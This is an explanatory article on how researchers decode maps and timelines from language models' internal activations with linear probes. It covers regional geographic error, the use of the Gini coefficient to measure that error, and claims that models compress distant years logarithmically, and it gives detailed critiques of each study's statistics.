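# Distortions in language models' internal maps of geography and time

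## How a map or timeline is read out of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting what comes next. The text mentions many places and dates, but nobody gives the network a separate atlas or calendar. Researchers can still estimate a town's latitude and longitude by applying a simple formula to the numbers the network computes when it processes the town's name. The estimates for thousands of names form a recognisable map of the world. The same procedure turns the names of historical people, songs or news events into a rough timeline.

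These maps and timelines also contain errors, some of them systematic. Some regions are less accurate than others, items appear too close to the centre of the data, and distant years appear too close together. How researchers produce the map affects what these distortions show about the model.

### From a name to a list of numbers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, this favours internal states that help with prediction. Information about where a town lies helps because sentences about the town go on to mention its climate, neighbours and currency.

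The models studied are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for every token, or piece of text, using the lists from the layer below for that token and the tokens before it. Each list is called an *activation*. In the Llama-2 models, which Meta released in 2023, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, depending on the model's size. A single entry does not necessarily correspond to anything a person would recognise.

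Most place names take up several tokens. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that, for one family of models, 97% of the names in a standard dataset had more than one token, with a median of three. The network has processed the whole name only when it reaches the last token, so researchers usually take the activation there.

### The probe

A *probe* is a simple decoder that researchers train after the model is finished, to predict some property from its activations. The model itself does not change. For geography the usual probe is linear: its estimate of latitude is a weighted sum of the entries in the activation, and its estimate of longitude is a second weighted sum with different weights. The weights come from *ridge regression*:

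$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^{T}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{T}Y$$

Here $A$ is a table of activations, with one row for each place name and one column for each entry in the activation vector. $Y$ holds the true answers, which are a latitude and longitude for each place, or a single column of years for a timeline. $W$ is the set of weights, so $AW$ is the table of predictions. The first term adds up the squared differences between the true and predicted values, and the second adds up the squares of the weights. A probe with thousands of weights per coordinate can fit chance patterns in its training names, and penalizing large weights discourages this. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\hat{W}$ is the set of weights that minimizes the whole sum, and the right-hand side gives it exactly, where $I$ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal,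 zeros elsewhere) and $T$ means swapping rows and columns.

Researchers place a new town by multiplying its activation by $\hat{W}$ and plotting the two resulting numbers. A probe's output positions for a whole set of names form a *decoded map*, or a decoded timeline. Researchers hold out some names, commonly a fifth, from the probe's training and score the probe only on those.

In this procedure, only $Y$ contains latitudes in degrees. There is no particular reason to expect a model to store positions in degrees, and even if it stores something like a map, the probe has to learn from thousands of correct answers how to convert it. A decoded map therefore depends on both the model's activations and the probe's training.

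### The 2023 study

Researchers found map-like structure in language statistics before large language models existed. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder recalls the best-known example, from the word vectors of the early 2010s. If you subtract the vector for France from the vector for Paris and add the vector for Italy, the nearest word should be Rome. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of cities from small language models and measured the error in kilometres. They concluded that the models contained limited geographic information. The largest model had 345 million parameters (adjustable weights).

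*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024, became the reference point for later work. It tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, each with tens of thousands of names, for a total of 186,669. The scores below are R² values for linear probes 60% of the way up the layers. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

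| Dataset | Names | What the probe predicts | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
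| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The world places came from DBpedia, a database built on Wikipedia. Each needed at least 5,000 page views over three years, which was a rough test of whether a model could be expected to know it. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 from any decade. Choices like these bias the data, for instance toward the English-speaking world.

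Gurnee and Tegmark trained a separate probe at every layer of three Llama-2 models and six smaller Pythia models. The scores rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Barenholtz later repeated part of the work and found that a probe on the last token of a place name already reaches an R² of roughly 0.5 before the first layer of Llama-2-7B has done any processing, and 0.88 by layer 24. Probes scored higher on larger models, and much higher on Llama-2 than on Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the gap between the two families to the amount of training text, which was two trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia.

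Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. It did only slightly better on world places (0.926 against 0.911 for the largest model) and slightly worse on headlines, so a weighted sum of the activations recovers nearly all the information about position that this network could. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name made the scores noticeably worse, which is harder to explain if each name simply retrieves a fixed position. They then looked for individual neurons that track place or date, and concluded that the models had learned rich representations of the real world and not just superficial statistics.

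Llama-2 is several generations old, so the table is best read as a historical record, but later studies still use the method. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey and colleagues (2024) applied the same world dataset and the same kind of probe to models of many sizes. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models on descriptions of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, then probed them layer by layer to see how the geographic information was organised.

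Some recent work doesn't use a trained probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial models that return one vector for a whole text and whose internal activations are private. They subtracted the vectors of late texts from those of early ones to get a direction for time, then ranked other texts along it. The ranking was fairly accurate for State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. This method gives only the order of the texts, not how far apart they are in time, but it doesn't require fitting thousands of weights to correct dates.

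### What the scores measure

R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average position every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value for item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. At 0.911, about 9% of the squared variation remains unexplained. Because the errors enter as squares, that is less impressive than it sounds: the typical error is the square root of 0.089, or about 30% of the spread of the data. On a world map 30% is a long way. For Llama-2-7B, Barenholtz found an R² of about 0.9 on some 6,000 test places together with a median error of 758 kilometres, not far short of the distance from Paris to Berlin.

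The same R² can also mean different things on different datasets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained decoders without a language model, using only counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. Spelling alone gave an R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.60 for historical figures, 0.46 for US places, 0.45 for headlines, 0.33 for New York City and 0.16 for entertainment. The world result of 0.911 is well above its spelling score, covering roughly three quarters of the distance between that score and a perfect one. For New York City, however, Llama-2-70B's 0.359 is within the margin of error of the spelling score and Llama-2-7B's 0.219 is below it, so borough names and numbers in the strings could account for everything the probes found there.

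Gurnee and Tegmark also saw that distance-based scores ignore how close together places are. An error of 500 kilometres can move Boston past both New York and Philadelphia, but in Siberia it may pass hardly any other place in the dataset. They therefore also reported *proximity error*. For Boston, this is the fraction of names whose predicted positions are closer to Boston's true location than Boston's own predicted position is. Zero is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. Llama-2-70B scored 0.071 on the world data, averaged over countries, and 0.262 on New York City, averaged over boroughs. However, proximity error would barely change if a probe moved a region with few places in the dataset hundreds of kilometres in one direction.

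Neither number distinguishes systematic error from random scatter, so a badly distorted map can still get a high score. Suppose every predicted position lies on the line between the true position and the average position, at 70% of the true distance from the average. This map has no random error, only shrinkage. Each error is 0.3 times the item's distance from the average, so R² is $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$, almost exactly the score of Llama-2-70B on world places. A fitted probe would undo such uniform shrinkage by rescaling its weights, and real distortions are messier. But the same limitation applies to them, because R² depends only on the total of the squared errors, not on their direction or where on the map they fall.

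In a less artificial example, Barenholtz replaced the probe with a rule that assigns each place the average coordinates of its country. The rule puts every town in Russia, including Vladivostok, at a single point, yet it scores 0.96, higher than any probe in the 2023 study.

### Reading a distorted map

Calling any of this a map draws on an old idea in philosophy called *structural representation*. An internal state represents something structurally when relations among its parts match relations among the parts of the thing it stands for. On a paper map of Europe, each dot corresponds to a city, and dots that are close together correspond to cities that are close together. Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, points out that someone travelling from Paris to Berlin relies on the distances and directions between the dots as well as on the dots themselves. He therefore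 defines structural representation as a mechanism that *uses* such a correspondence to accomplish a task. The use requirement matters because matching structures are so common that, if correspondence were enough, nearly anything would represent nearly anything. Williams (2025) examines this problem for language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Maps can also be wrong, and Facchin writes in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* that if a map keeps leading its user astray, we conclude that it misrepresents the terrain.

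Now suppose that a decoded map shifts all the towns of some region several hundred kilometres the same way. There are three readings of the shift:

- The model has a map of the Earth and the map is wrong, so the model misrepresents where those towns are.
- The activations accurately record patterns in the training text, and the shift comes from how people write about the region.
- The model has no map, only something coarser such as the country each town belongs to, and the probe supplies the geography from the coordinates in its own training data.

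Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) support the second reading in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that counts of which words occur near each other are enough to make coordinates and years linearly decodable. The third reading is close to an objection that Marcus raised in *muddles about models* as soon as the 2023 study appeared. He accepted the results but denied that finding something correlated with space shows that the model represents space. Gurnee and Tegmark had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that a probe could build a good world map by adding up separate country labels, each weighted by its country's latitude or longitude, and they tested for this by keeping whole countries out of the probe's training.

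## Which parts of the world are misplaced

In the most detailed regional study so far, probes' errors in placing towns were smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America and large in Oceania, South Asia and South America. A large average error can arise in several ways. The predicted positions of a region's towns may be scattered around the true ones. They may keep the right arrangement but be too far north as a group. Or they may cluster near one point, so that the towns appear in the right country but in mostly the wrong places within it.

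### Scatter, displacement and loss of detail

You can measure all three from the same data. For one country and one coordinate, such as latitude, you compare each town's true latitude with the probe's estimate.

- *Displacement* is the country's average error, keeping the sign. If its towns come out on average 3 degrees too far north, the displacement $b$ is +3.
- *Loss of detail* concerns the differences between towns. Subtract the country's average from the true latitudes, do the same for the predicted ones, and fit a straight line that predicts the second set from the first. The slope $\beta$ is 1 if differences between towns come out at full size, 0.5 if they come out at half size, and 0 if the decoded latitudes don't follow the true ones at all.
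- *Scatter* is what remains around that line. Its variance is $\sigma^2$.

Together they account for the whole mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and true latitudes:

$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + (1-\beta)^2\,V + \sigma^2$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the true latitudes inside the country. The sum is exact because a least-squares line leaves residuals uncorrelated with the true latitudes.

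Suppose the latitudes of a country's towns have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. One map puts every town 5 degrees too far north. Another puts every town at the country's average latitude. A third gets the average and the slope right but misplaces each town by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. All three have a mean squared error of 25, so you can't tell from a regional error figure which map you have.

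Real models show evidence of displacement and loss of detail. When Gurnee and Tegmark trained a probe without any places from a given country, it tended to put that country's places as a group in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong position. Holding out countries in this way raised the average proximity error for Llama-2-70B from 0.071 to 0.164. Displacement is easiest to see in held-out countries because a probe trained on a country's towns can usually correct the shift, provided the activations contain some information about which country a town is in.

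The rule from the previous section that places every town at its country's average position is an extreme case of lost detail, with $\beta = 0$ and hardly any displacement. Real probes are less extreme, but Barenholtz found that they also order places poorly within countries. Models' written answers show a similar pattern. In *GPSBench* (2026), a test of 14 models, Gemini-2.5-Pro named the right country for a pair of coordinates 96.5% of the time and the right city 23% of the time, though there are far more cities to choose from.

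### Error by region

The main evidence on regions comes from *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*. Godey and colleagues followed Gurnee and Tegmark's procedure on the same world places, but put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" In models that process text from left to right, the activation at the name can reflect only "Where is" and the name.

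The tests covered six families of left-to-right models (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, mGPT and Llama-2) and several models that read a whole sentence at once (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa-v3 and XLM-R). R² rose consistently with model size, and even the smallest models gave a rough world map. But BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times larger. The multilingual XLM-R and mGPT did somewhat worse than other models of their size, even though text in many languages presumably covers more of the world.

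Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more weights to fit. To check whether this explained the improvement, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores got slightly worse. This test is weak because duplicating every column in ridge regression has the same effect as halving the penalty $\lambda$ and gives the probe no new information. Some of the gain from size could still come from the probe's extra weights.

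The regional analysis used the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a text collection that is open to inspection. As the models grew, the mean squared error fell on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink significantly. A place-by-place map of Pythia-1B's error showed high values in Oceania, South Asia and South America. The error was lowest around the latitudes of North America and Europe and rose through the Southern Hemisphere.

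This probably understates the northern advantage, because the error is measured in degrees rather than kilometres. A degree of longitude is about 111 kilometres at the equator but only half that at 60° north, the latitude of Helsinki, so the same error in longitude is a smaller distance in Finland than in Kenya.

Some of the error in Oceania could come from the coordinate system, regardless of what the model has learned about the islands. Longitude jumps from +180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific, so Fiji and Samoa, which are neighbours, have longitudes more than 340 degrees apart. A linear probe can't represent that jump well.

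Mean squared error also combines displacement, loss of detail and scatter, so we cannot tell from the published figures whether South American towns are shifted together, squeezed toward the middle of their countries, or just noisy. The decoded maps in the paper show individual predictions coloured by continent, so readers can see that the continents separate but cannot estimate $b$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ for each country.

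### What the error follows

Godey and colleagues then looked for properties of a place that correlate with its error, including how often the training text mentions it. They counted mentions of countries rather than towns because many town names are also ordinary words. A search for the Swiss town of Fully, for example, would mostly find the English adverb. In a sample of 3.5 million documents from the Pile, they found 15 million exact matches for country names, covering 98% of the countries in the dataset. They then gave each town the count for its country.

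| Property | Relation to a place's error |
|---|---|
| Latitude | Places further south have larger errors; the relation slowly weakens as models grow |
| Longitude | Mild |
| Population of the place | None |
| Mentions of its country's name | More mentions go with smaller errors; mild, and not significant for the smallest model |

The number of times a country's name appeared correlated with its population (+0.52). Godey and colleagues conclude that demography seems to influence the text but not the models' representations, and that a minority of people benefit from the more accurate geography.

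The comparison is indirect because it uses two different measures of population. The population of an individual place did not predict error, whereas the population of a country predicted name counts. Testing whether probes are less accurate for populous countries would require comparing each country's average error with its total population, and the paper does not report that comparison.

The name counts are a rough measure too. Some country names are ambiguous, since Georgia is also an American state and Jordan is also a first name. Every town in a country gets the same count, so the count can't explain why the probe places one Brazilian town more accurately than another. The mild correlation is consistent with the idea that more text about a country improves its part of the map, but it would also appear if frequently mentioned countries supplied more of the places used to train the probe.

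### Larger models and the Gini coefficient

The paper's most striking claim is that larger models are more geographically biased. It rests on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For the average errors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of $N$ countries or continents, Godey and colleagues define it as

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |x_i - x_j|}{N \sum_i x_i}$$

The numerator sums the differences in error between all pairs of regions, counting each pair twice, and the denominator scales the sum by the total error. The usual definition has a further 2 in the denominator. Leaving it out doubles every value but doesn't change whether the coefficient rises or falls. If every region has the same error, $G$ is 0. $G$ rose with model size across both countries and continents.

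Whether this is a growing bias depends on what happens to the errors themselves. Suppose a small model has a typical error of 400 kilometres in one region and 800 in another, and a larger model brings these down to 100 and 400. Both regions have improved, the worse one by more kilometres, and the gap between them has narrowed from 400 to 300. In units of 100 kilometres, the coefficient for the small model is

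$$\frac{4 + 4}{2 \times (4 + 8)} = 0.33$$

and for the larger one it is

$$\frac{3 + 3}{2 \times (1 + 4)} = 0.60.$$

The coefficient has nearly doubled because, for two regions, it depends only on the ratio of their errors, which has risen from 2 to 4. Squaring the errors first, as a mean squared error does, raises the coefficient from 0.60 to 0.88.

Subtracting the same amount from every error raises the coefficient, because the differences in the numerator stay the same while the total in the denominator shrinks. Something close to this seems to have happened with the Pythia models, where errors decreased on every continent but the gaps between the errors stayed roughly the same.

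Larger models reduced error by a bigger proportion where it was already small, so scale did not even out the map. This inequality may matter to someone deciding whether a model is equally reliable everywhere. But the result doesn't show that any region got worse, or that the gap between the best and worst regions grew. It also doesn't show that the South fell behind, and the weaker correlation between error and latitude in larger models suggests otherwise.

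A few very large errors could also raise the coefficient. When a model confuses a town with a more famous place of the same name, the error can be thousands of kilometres, and squaring gives it even more weight relative to smaller errors. As the other errors shrink, countries with several such towns stand out more. Reporting the typical error in kilometres for each region and model size would help distinguish this effect from a general lag.

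### Measuring distortion without a probe

Before Godey and colleagues' study, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, looked for geography inside three small models (GPT-2, mGPT and BLOOM) without predicting coordinates. For each country, they collected 100 sentences from recent news that mentioned it and 300 that did not. They then looked for the units in each model whose activity best separated the two sets, which they called the country's "expert units". Two countries counted as similar if they shared a large proportion of their expert units, and the researchers used the strongest similarities to join all the countries into a network.

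Much of the network resembled real geography. Latin American, African and European countries formed groups, and India, Pakistan and Bangladesh were together. With English sentences from American news, about half the countries were linked to real neighbours within two steps. Other links were cultural. Australia, New Zealand and Canada formed a group, although Canada is across the Pacific from the other two. If a model's activations mix cultural similarity with distance, a map drawn from them could place Canada too close to Australia.

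The networks also varied with language. Faisal and Anastasopoulos translated the same American sentences to keep the content constant, and found that the scores for Russian, Greek and Korean were less than half those for English and French in models like mGPT and BLOOM. English news from countries other than the United States also gave poor networks, so a low score may reflect the news sample as much as the model. The smallest unit in the network is a country, so the network can't show scatter or loss of detail within a country.

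*Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2024) compares the real distances between the 50 largest cities on each continent with the distances between the models' vectors for their names. The match was poor nearly everywhere. For Llama 3, real distance accounted for 27% of the variation in vector distance in Asia and 18% in Europe, but only 5% to 10% on the other continents. These results are compatible with the high probe scores because a probe can pick out the few directions in the activations that carry position, while the distance between vectors also reflects everything else the model has learned about the cities.

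They also looked for regions that the vectors place too close to the rest of the world or too far from it. Their index is 1 plus the average vector distance from a country's largest cities to other cities, divided by 1 plus the average real distance, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. On this index, Oceania was abnormally close and Europe, especially its eastern part, was the most distant.

This finding is doubtful, because real geography alone could produce it. If a model's vectors contained no geography, so that all cities were equally far apart, dividing by real distance would still give Europe high values and Oceania the lowest, because Oceania is far from most large cities. The published averages look very much like this. In all eight models compared, Oceania's value is between 78% and 81% of Europe's, even in GeoLM, which was trained on map data. If the index reflected what each model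 had learned, this ratio would probably vary more.

The evidence on Africa is somewhat better, since part of it doesn't involve the division. In BERT, Burkina Faso, Mauritania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are among the countries whose cities are farthest in vector distance from the world's largest cities. Across the models, African cities tended to be nearer to Western cities than to their own neighbours. But spelling may affect even this evidence. London and Paris have their own entries in BERT's vocabulary, but Ouagadougou does not, so its vector is an average over fragments of the name.

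### Newer models

There seems to be no published breakdown of probe error by world region for any model released in 2025 or 2026. The regional results above come from Pythia and other models released in 2024 or earlier, and recent probing studies cover other questions.

Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to decode the positions of towns, all in mainland France, from Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, including one from January 2025. They fitted each probe to 100 towns and tested it on 900 others. Accuracy tended to improve with model size up to 32 billion parameters. Compressing a model's weights to 4 bits each made the decoded positions less accurate, and compressed models of about 70 billion parameters did no better than uncompressed ones of 7 or 14 billion. In a regional comparison that mixed compressed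 and uncompressed models, an effect of compression could therefore look like a difference in what the models had learned.

Decoupes and Guille also asked the models to write out coordinates. Some Llama and Mistral models left out the minus sign on longitudes west of Greenwich, which mirrored towns in Brittany to the east side of the meridian. A mistake in writing the number could alone cause this, so it doesn't show that the models misplace Brittany internally.

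Chu and colleagues probed newer models, but only within two cities. Feuerstein and colleagues used commercial embeddings to plot famous places from around the world, but did not report errors by region. Stonehenge and Machu Picchu appeared close to their true positions. The Statue of Liberty appeared far from its true position, possibly because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are such common words.

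The accuracy of recent models' output still varies by region. In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), models reconstructed travel routes less accurately in Africa, the Middle East, Oceania, South America and South Asia than in Europe, North America and Southeast Asia. The less accurate regions include all three where Pythia-1B had high probe error. But a model can fail to reconstruct a route for many reasons besides a distorted map, and models have learned about large cities in Oceania. When Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues asked Llama 3 which country large cities were in, it was right for 93% of those in Oceania, compared with 71% in both Africa and Europe.

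## How distant years are squeezed together

Some language models rate two years a decade apart as more similar when both are far from the present. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) reported this in *The Other Mind* after asking twelve models to compare pairs of years. They concluded that larger models form a subjective present and compress time logarithmically on either side of it, much as people do. The ratings give some support for compression around the present, but much less for the logarithmic curve.

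Each rating is a number between 0 and 1 that the model gives in response to a question, not a position on a timeline decoded by a probe.

### A million pairs of years

The experiment used all one million ordered pairs of years from 1525 to 2524. Each model rated the similarity of the two years in each pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (most similar). The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, six sizes of Qwen2.5 and four Llama 3 models, all now several generations old. As a control, Li and colleagues ran the same pairs with the word "number" in place of "year".

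They subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance, then compared it with three formulas:

- *Logarithmic distance* is $|\ln i - \ln j|$ for the years $i$ and $j$, treated as plain numbers.
- *Edit distance* is the smallest number of digits you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one year into the other.
- *Reference distance* is based on how far each year is from a reference year $R$, which they set to 2025. If both years are on the same side of $R$, it is $|\ln|R-i| - \ln|R-j||$. If they are on opposite sides, the two logarithms are added instead.

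The years 1990 and 2000 are 35 and 25 years before 2025, so the reference distance between them is $\ln 35 - \ln 25 = 0.336$. The reference distance between 1590 and 1600 is $\ln 435 - \ln 425 = 0.023$, about one-fourteenth as large.

| Pair | Years apart | Logarithmic | Edit | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 and 2000 | 10 | 0.005 | 3 | 0.336 |
| 1590 and 1600 | 10 | 0.006 | 2 | 0.023 |
| 1525 and 2000 | 475 | 0.271 | 4 | 3.00 |
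| 2000 and 2050 | 50 | 0.025 | 1 | 6.44 |

The ordinary logarithmic distance puts 1590 and 1600 slightly further apart than 1990 and 2000, because it shrinks the gaps between larger numbers, and therefore between later dates rather than earlier ones. The logarithm is also nearly linear between 1525 and 2524, with a ten-year gap shrinking by only about 40% from the start of that range to the end. Li and colleagues did not test the plain difference in years, but the logarithmic distance is a fair substitute for it.

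### The Weber-Fechner law

The reference distance borrows from a law about human perception. In the 1830s Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli is roughly a fixed proportion of the stimulus: $\Delta S / S = k$. If $k$ is 0.02, you can just tell 100 grams from 102, but at a kilogram you need a difference of 20 grams. Gustav Fechner then treated every just-noticeable difference as an equal step in sensation. Adding up steps of size $\Delta S/S$ gives a logarithm, so the strength of the sensation is

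$$\psi = c \ln (S/S_0)$$

where $S_0$ is the weakest stimulus a person can detect and $c$ is a constant. Each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. In the reference distance, the "stimulus" is the number of years between a date and the present.

Similar compression is plausible in a network trained on text, because a logarithmic code makes the best use of limited capacity when small magnitudes are much more common than large ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in web text and found that their frequency declined roughly as this explanation requires. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the distances between activations for numbers, durations and lengths fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one at all sixteen of the later layers tested. *Number Representations in LLMs*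 (2025) also found compressed number lines. But Cacioli did not test calendar years, and despite their compressed activations, both models performed at chance when asked to compare durations or lengths, possibly because the questions mixed units.

Li and colleagues took their rating method from *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025), in which six models rated the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. A blend of logarithmic and edit distance accounted for 73% of the variation in ratings on average. Edit distance made up more of the blend when the numbers were written as `str(…)`, a programmer's label for text. So a model's rating of two numbers depends partly on how alike they look when written.

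Marjieh and colleagues stopped at 999 because every number up to 999 is a single token in the models they used. Four-digit years can be split into several tokens, which is the problem they avoided. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) found in *Date Fragments* that Llama 3 and the GPT models usually split dates into three-digit chunks, while Qwen splits them into single digits. If Llama 3 splits 1990 into 199 and 0, that year has the same first token as every other year of the 1990s.

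### Which distance fitted which model

The appendix to *The Other Mind* gives the R² for each formula. The last column below is for the control, where the prompt referred to the same digits as numbers.

| Model | Logarithmic | Edit | Reference | Reference, as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.551 | 0.424 | 0.580 | 0.590 |
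| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.490 | 0.439 | 0.582 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.231 | 0.160 | 0.221 | 0.476 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.371 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.367 | 0.437 | 0.418 | 0.576 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.541 | 0.468 | 0.626 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.401 | 0.431 | 0.429 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.278 | 0.301 | 0.315 | 0.329 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.481 | 0.372 | 0.453 | 0.414 |
| GPT-4o | 0.449 | 0.401 | 0.535 | 0.647 |

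The reference distance fits best for six of the twelve models, but it is clearly ahead only for Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o. Its lead is less than 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, and it accounts for under 4% of the variation in Qwen2.5-3B. The fit does not keep improving with model size. In the Qwen family, it peaks at 14 billion parameters and falls to half that level at 72 billion.

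The control results are harder to reconcile with this interpretation. A plain number has no past or future, so a formula centred on 2025 shouldn't describe ratings of numbers especially well. Yet of the ten models with any fit for years, seven have a higher R² on the reference distance when the prompt calls the digits numbers than when it calls them years. The main change from numbers to years is that the logarithmic distance fits worse, which happens in all ten models. The reference distance often fits years better than the logarithmic distance does because of this decline.

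### Past, future and the first digit

The reference distance fits numbers well, probably because it adds the two logarithms for pairs on opposite sides of 2025, which makes these distances very large. In the formula, 2000 and 2050 are more than twice as far apart as 1525 and 2000.

Over all pairs of years from 1525 to 2524, about 94% of the variation in the reference distance comes from whether the two years fall on the same side of 2025. A model that only sorted years into past and future would therefore score an R² of about 0.94. The squeezing of distant years, which the formula was meant to capture, has very little effect on the score.

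A year's first digit splits the range in almost the same place, because it changes from 1 to 2 in 2000 and only 25 of the thousand years lie between that change and 2025. Checking only whether two years start with the same digit would give an R² of about 0.85, well above the best model's 0.626. The first digit could therefore explain the good fits for plain numbers.

Fitting $R$ to the ratings would have helped to separate these explanations, since a best value near 2000 would support the one based on digits. Li and colleagues instead fixed $R$ at 2025 in advance, arguing that ratings mix temporal, numerical and other properties, so a fitted reference year might be uninterpretable. That worry is reasonable, but the same mixture affects the fit at 2025.

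Their other method is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the formula. They slid a five-year window along the timeline and looked for the place where neighbouring years got the lowest similarity ratings. If a model separates years most finely around some date, the minimum should be there. They report a relatively clear minimum for five models:

- Llama-3.1-70B: 2010
- Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2011
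- Qwen2.5-14B: 2012
- Qwen2.5-72B: 2020
- GPT-4o: 2024

None of these years is 2000, so the change of first digit can't fully explain the pattern. In these five models, at least, neighbouring years seem to be most distinct somewhere in the recent past. The method can't determine whether similarity then rises logarithmically or along some other curve, and the other seven models have no clear minimum.

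The models also tended to rate pairs of future years as more similar than pairs of past ones. The reference formula can't reproduce this because it treats years before and after 2025 symmetrically. Li and colleagues suggest that text contains few distinct events for future years, so the models have little basis for distinguishing 2310 from 2320. The ordinary logarithm would also make future pairs more similar, but only slightly.

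Even a clean result would not by itself show how a model spaces years on an internal timeline, because ratings of similarity can depend on more than elapsed time. A person who knows that 1590 and 1600 are ten years apart could still call them more alike than 1990 and 2000, because the web arrived between the second pair. A model with an evenly spaced timeline could give the same answer for the same reason.

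### Neurons, layers and embeddings

To look for a mechanism, Li and colleagues recorded the activity of individual neurons in the ten open models as the models processed each date twice, labelled once as a year and once as a number. They kept the neurons that responded much more strongly to the "year" label for over 95% of the dates. These typically made up 0.67% to 1.71% of the neurons examined. In several models, the average activity of the thousand most selective neurons dipped around one date and rose on both sides of it, more sharply in the larger models.

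They then fitted the activity of the selected neurons in each layer to $\ln|2025 - x|$, where $x$ is the year, with separate fits for past and future. The best result they highlight is an R² of 0.756, for past years in layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B. Activity that rose in a straight line with distance from 2025 would score about 0.77 on the same fit, so the result shows that the activity tracks how long ago a year was, but not that the scale is compressed logarithmically. A comparison with a straight-line fit would have settled whether it is. They also picked the layer with the highest score out of several dozen, which inflates the reported fit.

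The next analysis used linear probes at each layer to predict the three distances between a pair of years, rather than a date, from the activation at the end of the prompt. In the small Llama models, the logarithmic distance was easiest to recover, and in the larger ones the reference distance caught up by the final layers. In the Qwen models, the logarithmic distance was easiest to recover at first, but it became harder to recover in later layers, where recovery of the reference distance peaked. Li and colleagues interpreted this as a progression from representing years as numbers to representing them as times.

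That may be right for the middle layers. But at the end of the prompt the model is about to produce its rating, so the last layers must contain information about that rating. Any formula that matches the ratings will therefore be easy to recover from those layers, whether or not the model has an internal timeline.

Finally, they asked whether the pattern was already in the training text. They took vectors for the same thousand years from three embedding models, which turn text into a single vector, and measured the similarity of each pair. Years in the distant past and future clustered densely. The reference distance fitted best for Qwen3-Embedding-8B (0.642) and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (0.568), while edit distance fitted best for Gemini's model (0.540, against 0.516 for the reference distance). However, embedding models are also trained networks that take the same digits as input.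 Their agreement with the chat models is consistent with a common source in the training text, but showing that would require counting words in the text. The formula's problem with the first digit also applies here.

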